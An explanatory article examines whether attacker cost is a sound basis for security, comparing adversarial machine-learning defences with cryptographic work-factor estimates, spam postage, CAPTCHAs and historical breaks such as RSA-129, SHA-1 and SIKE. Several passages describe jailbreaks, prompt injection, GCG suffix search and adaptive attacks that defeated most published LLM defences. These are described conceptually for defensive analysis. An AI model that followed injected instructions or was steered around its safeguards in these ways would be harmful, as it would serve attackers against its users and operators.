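# Cost-based security assumptions in adversarial machine learning and how better attacks undo them

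## What does it mean for a defence to rest on the attacker's cost?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. A few defences prevent an attack completely. Many more leave it possible but force the attacker to use extra computation, extra queries to the model or weeks of skilled work. Relying on such a defence means making a cost-based security assumption, which is that the defence is adequate because attacking it takes more of these resources than attackers can or will spend.

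Cryptography has relied on assumptions about attackers' costs for decades. An eavesdropper could in principle read most encrypted messages by trying every possible key, but encryption is useful because this would take far too long. Developers of AI systems now reason similarly about hosted models that limit each customer's queries, and about the safeguards that keep chatbots from helping with dangerous requests. Whether a high cost deters an attacker depends partly on what they stand to gain. The cost estimate is also doubtful, because it is almost always based on the lowest-cost attack published so far, and a less costly one can appear at any time.

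### Attacks and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified to make a model misclassify it or misbehave. The textbook case is a photograph with pixel changes too slight for a person to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a model's own user writes prompts to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf.

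Whether any of these counts as breaking a defence depends on the threat model, the defender's statement of which attackers the defence should withstand. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, the usual limit on capability is a distance. An altered image x′ counts as a valid attack on the original x only if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures how far apart the two images are and ε is a small number. Under one common choice of D, the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. This limits the change to the image but not the effort the attacker may put into searching for x′, and Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an "infinitely thorough" adversary. A cost-based defence also needs a limit on that effort, and its claim is hard to test if the limit is unstated.

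An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see what comes back. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) separate two black-box settings in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In the first, the attacker also receives the model's numerical scores for the possible outputs. In the second, the attacker sees only the finished text or label. Attacks that work from the label alone cost more because they need many more queries.

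Restricting access is therefore one way to make an attack harder. Keeping the defence's design secret is a much weaker way. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

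An attacker who knows the defence can mount an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security (2018)* defines this as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified and restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then patches the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and the attacker can construct a new one against the patched version.

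Defences are usually scored by the attack success rate, the share of attempts or targets on which an attack achieves its goal. This rate depends heavily on the attacker. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the test images and a second fools it on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring each image by the best attack against it.

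Adapting attacks to a defence can matter even more than varying them. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the 12, Spotlighting, marks trusted text with special delimiters and tells the model to attend to it. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

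A low success rate is also a cost to the attacker. If attempts are independent and cost the same, the average cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. At a 1% success rate, an attacker needs a hundred attempts on average, which might deter someone typing by hand but is no obstacle to someone using a script.

### What attackers pay, and the work factor

An attack's cost can be computation, queries, user accounts, labour, elapsed time or money. For example, a 2023 algorithm called GCG searches for a short string of text that makes a model comply with a forbidden request. According to Nasr and colleagues, it runs 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find a suffix of 20 tokens (word fragments).

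Labour is harder to count and is sometimes most of what an attack requires. Carlini and colleagues mention one team that tested a group of defences from a 2018 conference and spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. Published code would have removed most of that work without making the defences any weaker.

Money buys most of the other items, but some are much more expensive than others. An attacker with a warehouse of processors gains little from them if the model's host allows each account only a hundred queries a day, because the attacker needs more accounts, not more processors. An estimate in processor-hours can therefore be accurate and still leave out a cheaper attack that uses more accounts.

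The older security term for this is the work factor. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it in 1975 as a comparison between the cost of getting around a mechanism and the resources of a likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password. There are 26^4 = 456,976 possible passwords, which might be enough against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal. A large computer trying a million passwords a second gets through them all in under half a second. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so judging whether it is adequate requires an assumption about the attacker.

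Saltzer and Schroeder listed the work factor separately from their eight main design principles, as one of two ideas from physical security that apply "imperfectly" to computers, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*. Their reason was that the work factor of many computer protections cannot be calculated. A systematic attack on such a mechanism may be logically impossible, leaving the attacker to wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Experience gave grounds for concern, since by 1975 testers had tried to penetrate many general-purpose systems and had found in every one that users could write programs to reach information they had no right to.

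A hard barrier blocks a route entirely unless the attacker finds a separate flaw, while friction makes an attack tedious or slow but not impossible. Passwords are friction, and their work factor comes from counting the possibilities, such as 26^4 for four lowercase letters. Most defences of machine learning models are friction too, since the model has to accept inputs from strangers and the attacker can always keep searching for one that works. But the defender can't calculate the length of that search by counting, because it depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that searches for a working input, and on how well someone has tuned it to the defence.

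### Bits of security

Cryptographers express the work factor in bits. According to NIST's *security strength* glossary entry, an algorithm has N bits of security if breaking it takes 2^N operations, so each further bit doubles the work. In practice, "N bits" means that the best known attack takes about 2^N operations. For AES-128, a standard cipher with 128-bit keys, the reference point is a search through all 2^128 keys. For public-key systems such as RSA, attacks much faster than trying every key already exist, so an RSA key needs 3,072 bits to reach a 128-bit level.

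Breaking a system with 80 bits of security takes 2^80 operations, or about 1.2 × 10^24. An attacker who can perform 10^12 operations a second would need about 38,000 years. If somebody finds an attack that saves 20 bits, the work falls by a factor of about a million, to 2^60 operations, or about 1.15 × 10^18. The same machine can then break the same system in 13 days.

Defenders protect against such surprises with a security margin, the gap between the cost of the best known attack and the cost they require. Had the system started at 128 bits, the same 20-bit loss would have left 108 bits, and the machine in the example would need around ten trillion years. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficient. Even without a better attack, a thousand of these machines could break an 80-bit system in 38 years.

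Machine learning defences seldom have margins on this scale. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may depend on computational difficulty, but they distinguish cryptographic hardness from a requirement for a few days of processor time. They argue that a defence should not be called secure in the complexity-theoretic sense if a cluster of commodity GPUs can defeat it in 24 hours. They deliberately gave their own attacks generous resources, so their success rates show that a well-equipped research team could defeat the 12 defences, but not how few resources would have been enough.

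### Upper bounds and lower bounds

Let C be the cost of the cheapest possible attack, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. If a tester defeats a defence for $10,000, then C is at most $10,000, and later research can only lower this upper bound. The defender needs a lower bound, showing that C is at least some required amount R. No successful attack can establish this, however expensive it was, because the tester may have missed an attack that costs $10.

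NIST uses both readings. Most of the definitions in its glossary entry refer to the work "required" to break an algorithm, which is a lower bound. Two others refer to the work "expected to suffice", which is an upper bound and is what cryptanalysts can measure. The lower bound is the stronger reading because it covers even attacks that nobody has invented. It also appears in NIST's categories for post-quantum cryptography, the algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. Ounsworth (2024), in *security category reference*, quotes the lowest category, under which any attack that breaks the scheme must need resources comparable to or greater than those needed for a key search on a cipher with a 128-bit key.

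Failed attacks are only limited evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works, and they warn that attacks very often fail only because the tester made a correctable error in applying them. Running more random tests does not solve this. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who can direct the search towards the failure needs far fewer than a billion tries.

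The quantity a defender wants to measure usually has a clear definition. For an image classifier, it is the worst loss that any permitted change to an input can cause, averaged over inputs. Computing it exactly is normally intractable, so researchers report the result of the best attack they have instead. Proofs can give true lower bounds on robustness in some settings, mostly for small changes to particular images.

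Instead of a proof, cryptographers have a record of skilled people trying for years, without success, to beat the best known attacks on the main ciphers. That record is evidence about C, though some well-studied systems have still been broken. A defence that its designers tested for a few weeks has no comparable record. NIST says that developers adopt most mitigations in adversarial machine learning because these appear to work in practice, and that new attack techniques may defeat them.

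### How an estimate goes out of date

Even a careful estimate of how hard an attack is can become outdated. NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* advises organisations that have to replace old cryptography to plan for both algorithm breaks and more powerful computing.

Hardware improves gradually, so a defender can allow for it. If the computation that a dollar buys doubled every two years, an attacker would need 40 years to gain 20 bits from better hardware. A single paper with a better algorithm can deliver the same 20 bits without warning, against every system already in use.

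Third, the original estimate can be correct but irrelevant because the attacker avoids the problem that the defender modelled. The standard example from cryptography is a side-channel attack, in which an attacker infers a secret key from a program's running time or a device's power consumption instead of attempting the hard mathematics. In machine learning, an attacker who faces a strict query limit can develop adversarial examples against a substitute model. As Carlini and colleagues explain, such examples often transfer, even to a model with a different architecture and different training data. The limit still makes it hard to search for examples directly on the target, but the attacker has done the search on the substitute.

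Finally, a cost estimate for one target can mislead when the same attack works on many. The fixed cost of developing an attack is separate from the marginal cost of each further use. If 10,000 users have each encrypted the same known message under their own AES-128 keys, a single search through all 2^128 possible keys finds every user's key, so breaking all of them takes about as much work as breaking one. Elliptic-curve keys hold up better. With the standard attack, breaking m of them takes about √m times as much work as breaking one, so breaking 10,000 takes 100 times the work, or 1% as much per key. A universal jailbreak is a single method that makes a model answer many different forbidden requests in a domain, and nearly all of its cost is fixed. If it costs $10,000 to develop and 10,000 people copy it, the development cost is $1 per person, and each new user has to do little more than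 paste in some text.

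## When does a higher cost stop an attacker?

An attacker who is after money will compare what an attack costs with what it brings in. Suppose the attacker tries it on n targets. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each success is worth V, so an attempt earns pV − c on average. The attacker must also recover F, the fixed cost of developing the attack. The attack pays if

n(pV − c) > F.

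If F is $10,000, c is $1 and pV is $3, the attacker makes $2 per target and breaks even at 5,000 targets. An attacker who can reach only 1,000 targets would lose $8,000. The table shows how the break-even point changes when the attack or the defence improves.

| Change | pV | c | F | Targets needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | $3 | $1 | $10,000 | 5,000 |
| Attack succeeds twice as often | $6 | $1 | $10,000 | 2,000 |
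| Attempts cost half as much | $3 | $0.50 | $10,000 | 4,000 |
| Somebody publishes working code | $3 | $1 | $100 | 50 |
| Defender raises the cost per attempt | $3 | $2.90 | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| Defender raises it further | $3 | $3 | $10,000 | never |

A better attack can also raise V by gaining more from each success, or raise n by working on systems where the old attack failed.

An attacker with enough targets can recover any fixed cost F, but once the cost per attempt c reaches pV, every further target brings in nothing or loses money. For a hosted model, c includes what the provider charges for queries. Setting c just below pV protects less than it seems to, because a slightly better attack can sharply lower the break-even point. At $2.90 per attempt, an attack that succeeds 10% more often raises pV from $3.00 to $3.30 and cuts the break-even point from 100,000 targets to 25,000.

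### The same decision as a game

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, model the decision as a game between an attacker and a defender who can deploy either an ordinary classifier or a hardened one. They add a loss L that the attacker suffers when an attempt fails, for example because the failure helps the defender to detect later attempts. In the notation used here, an attack is worthwhile if

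p > (c + L) / (V + L).

An attack pays when pV > c + (1 − p)L, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of a success, c is the cost of an attempt, and L is the loss from a failure. Suppose a success is worth $30, an attempt costs $1, and 10% of attempts succeed. With no penalty for failure, the expected gain is $3 per attempt, and the attacker needs a success rate of only 3.3% to break even. A $5 loss per failure raises that rate to 17%, so the attack no longer pays.

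Samsinger and colleagues leave F out of their threshold because they assume that the attacker pays it even when no attack follows. Their result therefore applies to an attacker who has already prepared, and the condition that includes F determines whether preparing was worthwhile. They conclude that a rational adversary will attack whenever there is a slight chance of success, because punishment is rare and running costs are small compared with the reward, which puts the threshold close to zero. That may be true of someone who already has the tools, but a large F can still keep others from starting. They list their treatment of initial costs among the assumptions open to dispute.

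The defender has a threshold too, because hardened classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose hardening lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 40 points on attacked ones. Hardening then reduces total errors only if attacks make up more than 8/(8 + 40), or about 17%, of inputs. Samsinger and colleagues calculate thresholds of about 17% and 10% for two published defences, and think the real share of inputs under an attacker's control may be as low as 1%.

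*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gets a similar answer from a simpler model. If a classifier is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. Both calculations count every error equally, but Raff and colleagues point out that a fraudulent loan can cost a bank orders of magnitude more than an honest mistake. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the 17% threshold in the example falls to 0.2%.

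### Postage for e-mail

Spam is profitable at tiny success rates because c is close to zero. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed raising c by making the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message, an idea now known as proof of work. The sender's software combines the message, the time and the recipient's address, computes a "pricing function" of the result and attaches the answer. The recipient's software checks the answer and discards the message if the answer is wrong. One candidate function is a square root modulo a large prime. With a 1,024-bit prime, finding the root takes about a thousand multiplications by the best known methods, while checking it takes one.

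Dwork and Naor also required that solving many puzzles together take about as much computation per puzzle as solving one. Otherwise a bulk mailer could replace much of the work on each message with a one-time computation. One function they described fails this test because a known algorithm does much of the work once, in advance, and then solves each puzzle with far less computation than the long search it seems to need. They weren't very worried about such unexpected shortcuts, because a cheat who sent few messages would do little harm, and one who sent many would attract suspicion, after which the authority running the system could change the function.

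The problem was economic. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day to buy, power and connect. Spammers charged advertisers about 0.005 cents a message, so a machine costing $1 a day had to send 20,000 messages a day to break even. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds to solve for each message would limit the machine to that number.

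If postage drove some spammers out, the others could charge more. In the profit condition, V rises when a defence makes the attacker's product scarce. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents a message, and at that price a machine sending only 2,000 messages a day could cover its costs and earn its owner a dollar a day. Advertisers could afford that price, because about 0.003% of messages led to a sale, which came to $33 per sale, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. To hold each machine to 2,000 messages a day, the puzzle that serves as postage would have to take 43 seconds.

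A limit of 2,000 messages a day was about 33 times the 60 legitimate messages that the average computer sent, not counting mailing lists. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even for puzzles designed to run at similar speeds everywhere, solving speeds varied by a factor of four. That left a factor of about eight between normal use and the use that the scheme had to prevent, which is three bits on the scale used for ciphers.

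Spammers could also avoid paying by solving the puzzles on hijacked computers. If they had a million of these, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate mail would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, with a puzzle that takes nearly six minutes per message. Laurie and Clayton checked how limits of four and eight times the average would affect about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Between 0.6% and 1.6% of them exceeded these limits in a day. Measured by the hour, the share was 5% to 13%, because many people switch on a computer, send their mail and switch it off again.

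They had to correct this work. In their first version, from May 2004, they concluded that proof of work would not solve the spam problem. After a reader found an arithmetic error, the September revision claimed only that a simple scheme with a puzzle on every message was not viable. Adam Back, the inventor of a proof-of-work system called hashcash, had objected that postage could apply only to a sender's first message to a stranger. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that they had wanted to assess pure proof of work, and that such variants might change the numbers but brought many complications. ​​​​​​​

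Dwork and Naor's original proposal already included part of Back's idea, since it let recipients list frequent correspondents who could send them mail without solving a puzzle. If only strangers had to solve one, the puzzle could be much harder, but this would require lists and exceptions that Laurie and Clayton expected to be fragile.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as distorted text to retype, that a website uses to check that a visitor is human. It is meant to make automated abuse expensive by forcing the attacker to write software that can read the puzzle. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, found that attackers had mostly stopped writing such software and were paying people to solve the puzzles instead. In 2006 this cost about $10 per thousand puzzles. By 2010 retail prices had fallen to as little as $1 per thousand, so a CAPTCHA on a free e-mail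 account deterred only attackers who expected to make less than a tenth of a cent from the account.

Software struggled to compete with people who solved puzzles for 50 cents per thousand. The owner of one solving service told Motoyama and colleagues that automated solving was "a big waste of time." The researchers considered a program that costs $10,000 to write and solves 30% of the puzzles. Its owner would have to use it more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than hiring people. Websites usually changed their puzzles too soon for the developer to recover the cost of writing the program. When a program that could read some puzzles from the popular reCaptcha service became public in December 2009, it solved 18% of a sample of the current ones. By late January the service had changed its puzzles, and nobody had updated the program by the time of the study.

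CAPTCHAs still had some value. *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010) quotes Motoyama and colleagues' conclusion that they add friction to the attacker's business and let websites use more intrusive checks less often. Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* likewise says that whether a fee of $0.002 per access deters enough abuse is an empirical question.

Motoyama and colleagues warned that a technological breakthrough could make software competitive again, and image recognition has since provided one. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) got through 100% of the image puzzles in their tests of Google's system, where earlier researchers had solved 68% to 71%. They further trained a free image-recognition model on about 14,000 labelled pictures. The model's first guess was right for only 82% of individual pictures and it skipped some types of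 puzzle, so the 100% means it got through eventually, though it needed no more puzzles than people did.

A newer solver, described in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026), passed all 100 of its sessions on Google's demonstration page. It didn't skip any type of puzzle, because a general vision-language model handled those the specialised model did poorly on. Changing the puzzles is therefore a weaker defence than it was, since a general model may solve new ones with little extra work. If adapting a published solver costs $100 and it solves every puzzle, it becomes cheaper than human labour at 50 cents per thousand after 200,000 puzzles, ignoring computing costs.

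However, Plesner and colleagues found that Google's system also relies heavily on cookies and browsing history, not only on picture puzzles. In one experiment, they made every attempt from the same network address. The system began to present far more puzzles after 20 runs, and they gave up after about 200. The 2026 solver ran 100 sessions from a home connection without this problem. Both teams worked on a demonstration page, so we can't tell from either result how much a commercial site's other checks would add to the attacker's costs.

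### What real attackers do

Attackers who hijack computers or hire people to solve puzzles avoid the problem that the defender made expensive. Several researchers argue that attackers do the same with machine learning. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) discusses an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. Computing a subtle alteration to the sign takes effort and expertise, and it may not work on the model in the car. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice, but found no compelling example.

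In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) claim that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given adversarial machine learning a low priority. Apruzzese (2023) reports in slides on that work that a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. The researchers then obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort through by hand.

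Raff and colleagues give more examples of methods that are easier than attacking the model. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can edit the medical record instead of secretly altering the scan. Malware authors can get past antivirus software with standard tools that disguise a program's contents. Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight publicised attacks and judged that most didn't call for a hardened model, because ordinary security measures would have been enough or the attack posed little practical risk. One exception was an attack on the antivirus product Cylance. Anyone could buy the product and take it apart, which made the model itself easy to attack, and hardening it was one of the few workable remedies.

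There is better evidence that attackers rarely compute gradients than that they rarely optimise. Attackers can optimise without gradients, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and a defender who finds a malicious file usually can't tell how its author produced it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim about gradients for systems that detect network intrusions, but cites earlier work by Apruzzese rather than a new search.

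### Raising one cost among several

If an attacker can choose between several routes, the attack costs as much as the cheapest one. Suppose that fooling a classifier costs $2,000 and bribing an employee costs $300. A defence that makes the classifier ten times as expensive to fool leaves the attacker's cost at $300. If the company then raises the cost of bribery to $5,000, the attacker's cost rises to $5,000. Without the classifier defence, it would rise only to $2,000.

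So attackers' current habits partly reflect how difficult each kind of attack is now. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against hardening their models now, but they expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest route if companies improve only their other security. They recommend making hardened models part of a long-term plan.

A single measure can help a defender more if it affects every route of attack. A real prospect of prosecution does this, as does requiring a payment card at sign-up when all the attacks need an account. Retraining a model every few months can shorten the useful life of any attack on it, so the attacker has fewer targets over which to spread F. Gilmer and colleagues note that even an unreliable malware detector may help if it relies on features that are expensive for the attacker to change.

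### Attackers who do not need a profit

A government that wants one particular document, or an activist who wants to embarrass a company, may accept any financial loss. The defender then cannot estimate V as a sum of money, and making the attack unprofitable will not stop it. Their budget still limits these attackers. An attacker spends F + c/p on average to succeed once, or $10,010 in the running example if p is 10%. That is trivial for an intelligence service. Raff and colleagues say that governments need hardened models because their adversaries are states that can pursue many routes at once. They say banks need them too, because the rewards are so high that attacks never stop.

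Higher costs can still reduce the number of people able to attack. Suppose that, of 1,000 would-be attackers, 100 can afford to spend $10,000 and five can afford $1 million. If each attacker has a 1% chance of success, raising the cost from $10,000 to $1 million lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 63% to 5%. But the five who remain are probably the most capable. If each of them has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, and the defence has removed only the weaker attackers from the original 100.

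Safeguards aimed at low-skilled users depend on this kind of filtering, which lasts only as long as the successful attackers keep their methods private. If one of the five publishes a tool that anybody can run for $10, the other 995 people can afford the attack again.

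## How well have cost estimates in cryptography held up?

Cryptographers began publishing estimates of attack costs in the 1970s, and people have since carried out several of the attacks. We can therefore compare some estimates with the actual costs and ask whether the difference came from better algorithms or faster hardware.

| System | Early estimate | Later result | Main reason for the fall |
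| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA-129, a 129-digit number to factor | 40 quadrillion years on an imaginary fast machine (1977) | Eight months on about 1,600 ordinary machines (1994) | Algorithms |
| DES, a cipher with 56-bit keys | A $20 million machine (1977) | A machine costing under $250,000 (1998) | Hardware |
| SHA-1, a hash function | 2^80 operations (1995) | 2^61.2 operations, or about $11,000 (2020) | Algorithms, then hardware |
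| SIKE, a post-quantum scheme | At least 2^108 steps | One hour on one processor core (2022) | Algorithms |
| AES-128 | 2^128 operations (2001) | 2^126.1 operations, never carried out (2011) | Hardly any fall |

These systems aren't a random sample, since a dramatic break attracts more attention than a cipher that nobody manages to attack.

### RSA-129

In RSA, a public-key system, anyone can encrypt a message with a published number, but decrypting it normally requires that number's two prime factors. In August 1977 *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, and RSA's inventors offered $100 to the first person to decode it. One of them, Ron Rivest, had estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years with the best algorithm then known. His estimate assumed a machine that could do a modular multiplication on numbers of that size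 in a nanosecond.

*The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, whose title is the message, describes how Atkins, Graff and colleagues decoded it in April 1994. About 600 volunteers ran the team's software for just under 220 days, mostly at night and on weekends. The computation took 4,000 to 6,000 mips-years. One mips-year is a year's work for a computer that executes a million instructions a second, roughly the speed of a large minicomputer in 1977.

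Rivest could not remember how he had reached his figure. Atkins and colleagues suspect that he used Pollard's rho method and miscounted the zeros, in which case he should have said 4 quadrillion years. The rho method finds a prime factor p after about 2√p steps, so the work grows tenfold for every two digits added to p.

The team used a newer algorithm, the quadratic sieve. To factor a number N, it looks for two numbers x and y whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, instead of searching for p directly. N then divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). About half the time, one of N's two primes divides x − y and the other divides x + y. The greatest common divisor of N and x − y is then one of those primes, and it can be computed quickly.

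Suppose an attacker wants to factor N = 1,649. Dividing 41² by N leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² by N leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by N. Dividing 41 × 43 by N leaves 114. The attacker subtracts 80 from 114 to get 34, which shares the factor 17 with N, and dividing N by 17 gives the other factor, 97.

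The algorithm looks for remainders whose product is a square. It collects remainders that factor entirely into small primes, such as 32 = 2^5 and 200 = 2^3 × 5^2, and combines them so that every prime appears an even number of times. Each small prime divides the candidates at regular intervals, so a program can mark them off in bulk without testing each one, which is called sieving. For the 129-digit number, the team used about 524,000 primes and collected 8.4 million useful relations. A parallel computer then took 45 hours to find the combinations. The first three failed to factor the number, and the fourth gave the factors.

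The sieve's work grows much more slowly than the rho method's as N gets longer. Going from 120 to 129 digits raised the sieve's predicted work from 825 to about 4,200 mips-years, a factor of five. With the rho method, nine more digits multiply the work by 10^(9/4), or about 180.

Rivest's imaginary machine can be used to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better hardware. Atkins and colleagues rate it at about 3 million mips and estimate that, with the sieve and fast enough memory, it could have factored the number in less than a day. By that estimate, better algorithms alone cut the time from 40 quadrillion years to less than a day, a factor of more than 10^19. The volunteers' computers together averaged only 7,000 to 10,000 mips, hundreds of times slower than the imaginary machine. Cheap workstations still lowered the cost, since the same computation in 1977 would have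 occupied 4,000 to 6,000 minicomputers for a year.

Atkins and colleagues also considered 512-bit RSA keys (about 155 digits), which were in wide use. They thought their own program would need at least 500,000 mips-years to break one, but they expected any serious attacker to use a newer algorithm, the number field sieve, and made no firm prediction. Another team factored a 512-bit number with the number field sieve in 1999, using about 8,000 mips-years of computation.

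### DES and SHA-1

DES became the US government's standard cipher in 1977. Its 56-bit keys allow about 7.2 × 10^16 possibilities. That year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a smaller machine for less than $250,000. It tried about 90 billion keys a second and found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours, after trying roughly a quarter of the possibilities. It tried at least seven times as many keys per second per dollar as Diffie and Hellman had projected.

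Some algorithms for attacking DES take less computation than trying every key, but they need far more data. Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis, from 1993, needs about 2^43 blocks of text that the attacker already has in both plain and encrypted form. That is 70 terabytes under a single key, far more than a typical victim would have encrypted. Trying every key therefore remained the practical attack, and the cost estimates for DES were fairly accurate. DES was breakable because its key was too short, as Diffie and Hellman had warned at the start.

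SHA-1 was broken mainly by better algorithms. A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 160 bits long for SHA-1. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. An attacker who finds one can get a harmless file signed, then attach the signature to a harmful file. With any 160-bit fingerprint, an attacker can expect to find a collision after comparing about 2^80 random files, which was the original estimate for SHA-1.

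In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu estimated that finding a collision in the hash function SHA-1, meaning two files with the same hash, would take 2^69 operations. Their method chooses the files so that the differences between them tend to cancel out inside the function. Nobody produced an actual collision until 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI did so with about 2^63 operations, using 6,500 years of CPU time and 110 years of GPU time. By 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin had reduced the work to 2^61.2 operations, or about $11,000 of rented GPU time.

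At the same price per operation, 2^80 operations would cost about $5 billion. Better algorithms reduced the number of operations, and therefore the cost, by a factor of about 460,000. Improvements in hardware made the remaining work affordable, at a fairly predictable rate. In 2012 Jesse Walker, an Intel engineer, projected that a collision using the best attack of the time would cost $2.8 million that year and $173,000 by 2018 as processors improved.

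Attackers' estimates can be wrong too. In 2009 three researchers announced a method for finding SHA-1 collisions in only 2^52 operations, but withdrew it because they had miscalculated. The 2005 result was sound, however, and it gave defenders 12 years to replace SHA-1 before anyone published a collision.

### SIKE

The users of SIKE had no such warning. SIKE was a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, based on a design from 2011. Its secret is a route through an enormous network of elliptic curves, where each step is a map, called an isogeny, from one curve to a neighbouring one. An outsider sees the curves at the two ends, and the designers based their cost estimate on how hard it is to find a route between them. The smallest version had about 2^216 possible routes. Searching from both ends until the searches meet takes about 2^108 steps and an impossible amount of memory.

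Two users can turn their secret routes into a shared key only if each also publishes where their route sends certain known points on the starting curve. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those points to find a user's secret route. Their attack guesses the route's first few steps, then uses the published points to join two elliptic curves into one two-dimensional object. By a theorem Ernst Kani proved in 1997, a particular chain of maps from this object leads back to two separate curves if the guess is right, and almost never does if it is wrong.

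The attacker can check the route one piece at a time. In the smallest version, the route that Castryck and Decru recovered has 137 steps, with about three choices at each. Checking the steps in turn takes at most a few hundred tests, while a blind search would have to cover 3^137 routes. The attack took about an hour on one processor core, or around 2^43 cycles, and owed essentially nothing to faster hardware.

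Castryck and Decru's method needs the extra points, so it does not solve the problem whose difficulty the designers had estimated. The designers' mistake was to assume that these points would not help an attacker. One hint came in 2017, when Christophe Petit showed that such points helped against some modified versions of the scheme. But the version submitted to NIST seemed unaffected, and NIST had advanced it to another round of evaluation less than a month before the attack appeared.

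### AES

AES replaced DES in 2001, and the estimated work needed to break it has hardly changed since. Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published the best known attack on the full AES-128 cipher in 2011. It takes 2^126.1 operations, which makes it less than four times faster than trying every key, and it also needs the victim to decrypt up to 2^88 blocks of the attacker's choice. A machine performing 10^12 operations a second would take about 3 × 10^18 years to complete the attack.

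AES-128 scrambles its input in ten similar rounds, and cryptanalysts usually test attacks on versions with fewer rounds. By 2013 they could break a seven-round version faster than by trying every key. In July 2026 researchers used an AI model to help find a new attack on a round-reduced version, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but the attack affects no system in use. The remaining rounds are a security margin, and outsiders can see whether it shrinks.

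One reason AES has held up better than RSA or SIKE may be that a public-key system needs a mathematical relationship between the public and secret keys, which a clever algorithm can exploit, while a cipher like AES does not. However, SHA-1 doesn't need such a relationship either, and attacks have still reduced its security by almost 19 bits.

### Quantum estimates for RSA

In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer efficiently factor the large numbers that RSA encryption relies on. Nobody has built a machine large enough to use it on a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum size today, but researchers have estimated what such a machine would need. They measure its size mainly in physical qubits, the basic units of quantum memory. Physical qubits are error-prone, so a computer has to combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit.

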